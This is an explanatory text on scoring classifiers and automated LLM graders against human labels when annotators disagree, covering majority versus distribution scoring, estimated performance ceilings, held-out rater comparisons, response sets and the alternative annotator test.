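Suppose 60 percent of people choose one label and 40 percent the other on every comment in a test set, and the more popular label varies from comment to comment. A model that always gives the more popular label scores 100 percent against the majority label. A randomly chosen person scores 60 percent, and two randomly chosen people agree 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

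| | Score against the majority | Score against one random person |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always gives the popular label | 100% | 60% |
| Model that gives the popular label 60 percent of the time | 60% | 52% |
| A person | 60% | 52% |

The first model scores far higher than people do because it predicts the most common opinion, which doesn't show that it recognises hateful comments better. On an opinion task, the 40 percent of people who disagreed with the majority weren't wrong. The second model reproduces the range of human opinion exactly, yet it scores 40 points lower against the majority label. If the answer key held one randomly chosen person's label for each comment, no model could score above 60 percent on average.

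A score of 75 percent could therefore be poor or unattainable, depending on the answer key. To interpret it, the team has to know what a person and the best possible model would score on the same items.

### Scoring agreed and disputed items separately

The simplest remedy is to report results for agreed and disputed items separately, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did for their Arabic comments. GPT-5.6 Terra and the two models they trained on majority labels were wrong on 9 to 23 percent of the unanimous comments and 30 to 45 percent of the disputed ones, depending on the model and the dialect. Every disputed comment had one dissenter among its three annotators, so an annotator picked at random would also have been counted as wrong on 33 percent of them.

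Models with similar overall scores also made different mistakes. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had an F1 of 0.80, and the better of the two trained models had 0.77. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were comments it wrongly labeled sexist, and it flagged more than half of the comments that only one annotator had called sexist. The trained models missed 12 to 26 percent of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3 to 11 percent.

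One person then sorted a selection of the errors by topic. Of 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged as sexist, 35 gave religious advice or rules about women's dress and behaviour, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 not sexist. People choosing between these models for a website would probably care more about these errors than about a 3-point difference in F1.

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) grouped whole questions, rather than individual items, by how much people agreed on the answers. People answered five questions about 300 posts that TikTok had removed, most of them connected with a German state election. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.667 for two questions, such as whether a post was political, and below it for three, such as whether a post was intolerant. The researchers scored models against the majority answer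 on the first two questions and against the distribution of human answers on the other three.

They conclude that larger models do best where people agree but often do worse than medium-sized ones where people disagree. The evidence is mixed: on intolerance, the medium-sized model in each of two families came closer to the human distribution than the largest one, but on the two entertainment questions, the largest Qwen model did best in its family. The medium-sized Qwen model also missed many posts on the high-agreement questions, so its good result on intolerance may partly come from a tendency to answer "no". Because the two groups of questions were scored differently, the results can't be used to measure how much harder the disputed questions were.

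### Comparing predicted and observed distributions

A team can score how well a model predicts disagreement by comparing the share it predicts for each label with the share of annotators who chose that label. One measure is cross-entropy, which also serves as a training loss. Another is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between shares, which Pandita and colleagues called total variation. With two labels, it is twice the difference for either label, so it runs from 0 to 2. For a comment that three of five annotators labelled "hateful", three predictions compare as follows.

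| Predicted share for "hateful" | Against the majority | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Correct | 0 | 0.67 |
| 90% | Correct | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 100% | Correct | 0.8 | Infinite |

Cross-entropy is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to a label that an annotator chose. Evaluators avoid this by replacing the zero with a small number, but the score then depends on that number. If two of three annotators choose a label that the model gave zero probability, cross-entropy is 3.1 with a replacement value of 0.01 and 6.1 with 0.0001. Bazaid and Zubiaga chose the Manhattan distance as a main measure for this reason, since their language models could predict only 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes out of 3.

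When panels are small, the Manhattan distance can also give overconfident models better scores. Suppose 85 percent of people consider a comment hateful and three of them label it. All three will say "hateful" 61 percent of the time. A model that correctly predicts 85 percent has an average distance of 0.37 from the panel's votes, while one that predicts 100 percent has an average distance of 0.30. Cross-entropy would give the correct prediction the better average score, so it is worth reporting both measures.

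An average distance also doesn't show whether a model can identify which comments divide people. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested this by having each model pick out the disputed comments. Marking every comment as disputed gave an F1 of 0.47 on the combined test set. Only one trained model did better, by marking 49 percent of comments as disputed when 31 percent were. They also measured how often a model ranked a disputed comment above a unanimous one, where chance gives 50 percent. A simple word-count method did so 59 to 60 percent of the time, and the best trained model 67 percent.

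### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Researchers have compared such methods in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements, in which teams test their systems on the same data. The first, in 2021, included only one subjective task, detecting humour in English. The second used only subjective tasks, and *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the paper describing it, argues that pooled labels are obviously inappropriate for training on such tasks. The organisers scored systems by both cross-entropy and F1. More than 130 groups registered, and 30 submitted predictions.

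*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition, which broadened the tasks further but drew fewer participants than the second. For unordered labels, it replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance as the scoring measure. The competitions have also scored predictions of individual annotators' labels by the share that were wrong.

The choice of measure can change which team ranks first. In EXIST, a 2023 competition on identifying sexist tweets, six annotators labelled each tweet. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that the team that ranked first on yes-or-no answers came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored systems against the distribution of labels.

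Scoring the prediction for each annotator is the most demanding of these methods. Suppose that annotators 1, 2 and 3 out of five call a comment hateful, and a model predicts that annotators 3, 4 and 5 will. The Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual splits is 0, because both are 3 to 2, but the model got four of the five annotators wrong. Predicting "hateful" for everyone would have got only two wrong.

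Individual scores can also show whose judgement a model resembles. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, one of the three Moroccan annotators labelled 35 percent of comments sexist, while the other two labelled 53 to 54 percent sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the first on 73 percent of comments and with the others on 83 to 85 percent. The two trained models agreed about equally with all three. GPT-5.6 Terra's higher agreement with two of the annotators may mean only that it also labels comments sexist often. A team can calculate these scores only if the dataset records which annotator gave each label, and many datasets don't.

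### Estimating the best possible score

If 60 percent of people choose the popular label, a model that must guess one random person's label will be wrong at least 40 percent of the time. In general, if *p* is the distribution of labels for an item, then

lowest possible error = 1 − (the largest share in *p*)

The average over all items is the error that no model can avoid, and subtracting it from 1 gives the ceiling on accuracy. A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree. In this example, two people agree 52 percent of the time, but the best model matches one person's label 60 percent of the time.

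Nobody knows *p*, and a few labels give a misleading estimate of it. With three annotators and a true split of 60 to 40, the panel is unanimous 28 percent of the time and splits 2 to 1 otherwise. The majority's observed share averages 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 2/3, or 76 percent, so the unavoidable error seems to be 24 percent instead of 40. A developer who relied on this estimate would think the model had much more room to improve than it did.

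Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied this problem with GoEmotions, which has an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Entropy calculated directly from the labels is too low by roughly (*K* − 1) / (2*n* ln 2) bits, where *n* is the number of annotators and *K* is the number of labels that people might plausibly choose. With three annotators and five plausible labels, that is about 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss. Inoshita compared several statistical corrections for this bias. He also split each text's annotators into two groups, so that he could build the ceiling from one group's labels and score the model on the other's.

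Estimates of how much error no model could avoid depended almost entirely on the method. With the emotions sorted into seven classes, a publicly available classifier had an error of 39 percent, and estimates of the unavoidable share of that error ranged from 38 to 103 percent. Depending on the estimate, the classifier either had plenty of room to improve or was already as good as any model could be. A share above 100 percent is impossible and means that the estimated ceiling on performance was too low or that information had leaked between training and testing.

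Some of the disagreement also comes from annotators' mistakes, which would make the unavoidable part of a classifier's error look too large. Inoshita tried to correct for these mistakes statistically, but he had too few annotators to fully separate this correction from the one for small panels. The only claim that held under all his methods was that at least about 33 percent of the classifier's error was unavoidable. For the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, his cautious estimate for an off-the-shelf classifier was 41 percent.

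These ceilings apply to models that are given only the text and predict the labels of that group of annotators. A model that is also told who the annotator is could score higher without being better at recognising emotions. Clearer guidelines or fewer classes would also change the ceilings.

### Comparing an automated grader with a person

Developers often test an automated grader by pooling several people's scores for each item and checking how closely the grader matches the pooled score. They may then compare this with how closely people match each other. Agreement between people is usually lower, partly because a pooled score is easier to match than one person's score.

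For example, suppose 80 percent of people choose the popular label on every item. Two people then agree 68 percent of the time, but a sixth person matches the majority of a five-person panel 77 percent of the time, because the majority cancels out some of the panel's unusual answers. An automated grader as good as that sixth person would also score 77 percent, and would seem to beat people by 9 points if its score were compared with the agreement between two people. Comparing the grader with panel members is also unfair, because each member helped decide the majority and so matches it 81 percent of the time.

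In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three software engineering datasets, using the grader that performed best in each original study. They held out one rater at a time and compared that rater's scores with the median of the others' scores.

| Task | Items | Raters per item | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge summaries of program code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
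| Judge commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Judge how readable code is | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

People often disagreed on these tasks. All three raters gave the same score to between 30 and 64 percent of the code summaries, depending on the programming language and the quality they were rating. For about half of the commit messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least 2 points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

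The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the human annotators, between a held-out annotator and the others' median, and between the automated grader and the median of all the annotators.

| What the raters judged | People with each other | Held-out person | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: adequate content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
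| Python summaries: adequate content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The grader seems to beat people on "why it changed" and readability in the usual comparison, between the second and last columns. Compared with a held-out person, it does worse on all nine, and only the gaps on those two, 0.03 and 0.12, are small enough to be due to chance.

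The held-out baseline is rougher for the code summaries because, with three raters, it compares one person with only two others. It makes little difference there, since the graders already did worse than the human raters in the usual comparison.

### Why a grader can seem better on disputed items

The usual comparison, between a grader's alpha and the raters' alpha with each other, makes graders look best on items people disagree about. On commit messages whose scores differed by at least 2 points, GPT-4's alpha for "why it changed" was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with each other was 0.40. A held-out person reached 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.06, small enough to be due to chance.

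For the code summaries, holding out a person didn't remove GPT-4-turbo's lead. On the few summaries to which all three raters gave different content scores, its alpha was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The held-out person's alpha was about zero for both, so GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people by 0.43.

This lead could come from the way the researchers selected the items. Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question about many items, and we keep only the items on which they disagree, so that their agreement is zero. Any third rater, even one answering at random, must match exactly one of them on each item. The third rater's agreement therefore averages 50% across the two people, which is higher than their agreement with each other.

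He and colleagues tested this by scoring a person in the same way as GPT-4-turbo. They held out one of the three raters and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The held-out rater also seemed to outperform people, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's original lead is therefore no evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than a person does.

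He et al. had six raters for each commit message, so they could use three to select the disputed messages and the other three to score everybody. When they did this, GPT-4's lead on "why it changed" fell to 0.03.

Selection has the opposite effect on items that everyone scored the same, because a held-out person's alpha on them is automatically 1. When only the other raters decided which commit messages counted as agreed, the held-out person's alpha fell to 0.93 for "what changed" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4's was still clearly lower on both.

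### Newer graders and a single score

He and colleagues also tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, with the original prompts, and two systems that combine several judgements, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, both running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. None of the five beat the original grader on more than four of the nine judgements. On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 and GPT-5.5 had −0.01. A grader that is consistently stricter than people gets a lower alpha, so new prompts might improve some of these results.

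The exceptions were conciseness, where CodeVisionary did about as well as a held-out person, and readability, where its alpha was 0.52, compared with 0.40 for the person. The readability lead was too large to be chance in a stricter check that kept the held-out person's scores out of the selection. But the lead is based on 124 pieces of code rated by nine students who agreed poorly with each other.

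The researchers propose ranking graders by a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement. For each item, it uses three average distances: *D*, between the grader's score and the human scores; *R*, between the human scores and those of a random scorer based only on how common each score is; and *C*, between the human scores themselves. Each item's weight *w* is *R* − *C*, or 0 if that is negative.

score = Σ *w*(*R* − *D*) / Σ *w*(*R* − *C*)

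A grader gets 0 if it does no better than random scoring, and 1 if it agrees with individual people as closely as they agree with each other. In the researchers' example, three people rate each of three items from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common in the dataset.

| Human scores | *C* | *R* | Weight | Grader's score | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
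| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | – |

The score is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. The third item drops out because people agree on it less than random scores would. Dropping such items makes the ranking less noisy, but the score then reveals almost nothing about how a grader treats disputed items. A score above 1 doesn't prove better judgement, because a grader that always gives a middling score can be closer to each person than people are to each other.

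### When a person would accept more than one rating

The discussion so far has assumed that each rater has one answer in mind, but instructions are often loose enough that a single rater considers several ratings correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters, who may each be sure of their own answer.

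Most projects use forced choice, where raters must pick one option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, proposes asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable, and calls the selection a response set. For the question "Is this answer toxic?", a rater's response set could be "yes", "no" or both.

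Suppose half of all raters think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a chatbot reply, and these raters pick "toxic" 20 percent of the time when they have to choose. Over many runs, Grader A accepts only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both as often as people do, but when it accepts both and has to choose, it picks "toxic" 80 percent of the time. Grader B never accepts both.

| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | Says "toxic" when forced to choose | Accepts "toxic" at all |
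|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 30% | 70% |
| Grader A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60% | 70% |
| Grader B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

With forced choice, grader B matches people perfectly and grader A seems to get the majority label wrong, but with response sets, only A matches perfectly. The difference matters if a company blocks any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. People and grader A would block this reply, but grader B would let it through.

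Guerdan and colleagues describe how forced choices arise in three steps. Let θ be the shares of people who would hold each response set if they rated carefully, *E* the errors they make through inattention, and *F* the way they pick one option from a set. The observed shares are then

*O* = *F*(*E*θ)

A team that uses forced choice observes only *O*, and many combinations of the other three produce the same *O*. In the table, people and grader B both have an *O* of 30 percent, but it results from different combinations. The usual agreement measures can't detect this difference, however many raters the team adds.

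The researchers tested five commercial models as graders of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The grader they selected with a common validation method performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected after allowing for indeterminacy. This figure comes from the early version of the paper, and the researchers revised their experiments for the later one. The figure also depends on assumptions. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to infer the response sets, and they assumed that all raters make errors at the same rate and choose from a given set in the same way. Raters on the website might not all choose in the same way, since Ben called comments hateful more readily than Anna did.

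Collecting response sets directly avoids most of this guesswork. With two labels, a team can get the same information by adding a "both are reasonable" option and telling raters to use it whenever it applies. Raters may still mark both labels as reasonable to avoid a hard decision, just as they can overuse "cannot tell".

### Testing whether a grader can replace an annotator

A team may want a yes-or-no answer about whether a model is good enough to use in place of another annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

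1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna.
2. For each item, check whether Anna's label or the model's label matches more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Anna, and the share on which she did at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract a discount from Anna's share, because people cost more. The suggested discount is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
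5. Test whether the model's share is higher than Anna's discounted share by more than chance would explain.
6. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 comments Anna does better on 20, the model does better on 15 and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, Anna's share is 0.85 and the model's is 0.80. If Anna's share is discounted by 0.1, the model is ahead by 0.05, which could easily be chance, so it doesn't beat her. With a discount of 0.2, it is ahead by 0.15 and does beat her. The result therefore depends on how much the team thinks Anna's work is worth, and the model can pass even though it did worse than she did.

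Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed, in some cases only after seeing a few examples. With discounts below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset, and with discounts above 0.3, nearly every model passed. So passing the test means little unless the team reports and justifies its discount.

The test also assumes that the annotators' combined answers approximate the truth well. If the annotators are careless, a mediocre model can beat them, so Calderon and colleagues also ask teams to report agreement between the annotators. They prove that a model does best on their test by always giving the majority label, or the average when the labels are numbers. A model could therefore get a perfect result on an opinion task without ever expressing a minority view. For such tasks, they suggest changing the test to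 give minority labels more weight.

A model can also pass by giving almost everything the most common label. In one dataset, people rated whether summaries were consistent with the original text, and 89 percent of their ratings were 5 out of 5. The small model Mistral-7B passed the test for consistency because it also gave almost every summary a 5, while stronger models failed. Across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare ratings more weight, which would penalise a model that can't find the inconsistent summaries.

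The original test suits projects in which the same annotators label every item, which is unusual in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require this. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement in the mixed panel is meaningfully lower than in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

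### Comparing the three methods

These methods answer different questions about a grader, so one grader can do well on one and badly on another.

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out person, with controls for selection | The grader matches the panel about as well as another person would | Whether that is good enough for the intended use |
| Response sets | The grader accepts the same range of ratings as people do | Whether people's range is the right one |
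| Alternative annotator test | Using the grader instead of another annotator is reasonable at the chosen discount | Whether the grader is as good as the annotator, and whether it represents minority views |

The model from the start of this section, which always gives the popular label although 40 percent of people disagree, would easily beat a held-out person and get a perfect result on the alternative annotator test. But its response sets would never include the less popular label, so they would not match people's. The first two results are the relevant ones for a company that wants a cheap substitute for a majority vote, but the company couldn't use the model to find out which replies some users could reasonably object to.

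All three methods also treat people's judgements as the standard, so they can penalise a grader for correct labels that the annotators missed. Suppose 10 of 100 comments contain the neo-Nazi code, and the grader detects it but every annotator misses it. If the grader and Anna do equally well on the other 90, her share is 1.00 and the grader's is 0.90. Even with the discount for crowdworkers, the grader only ties with her, so its correct labels on those 10 comments make it fail the alternative annotator test.
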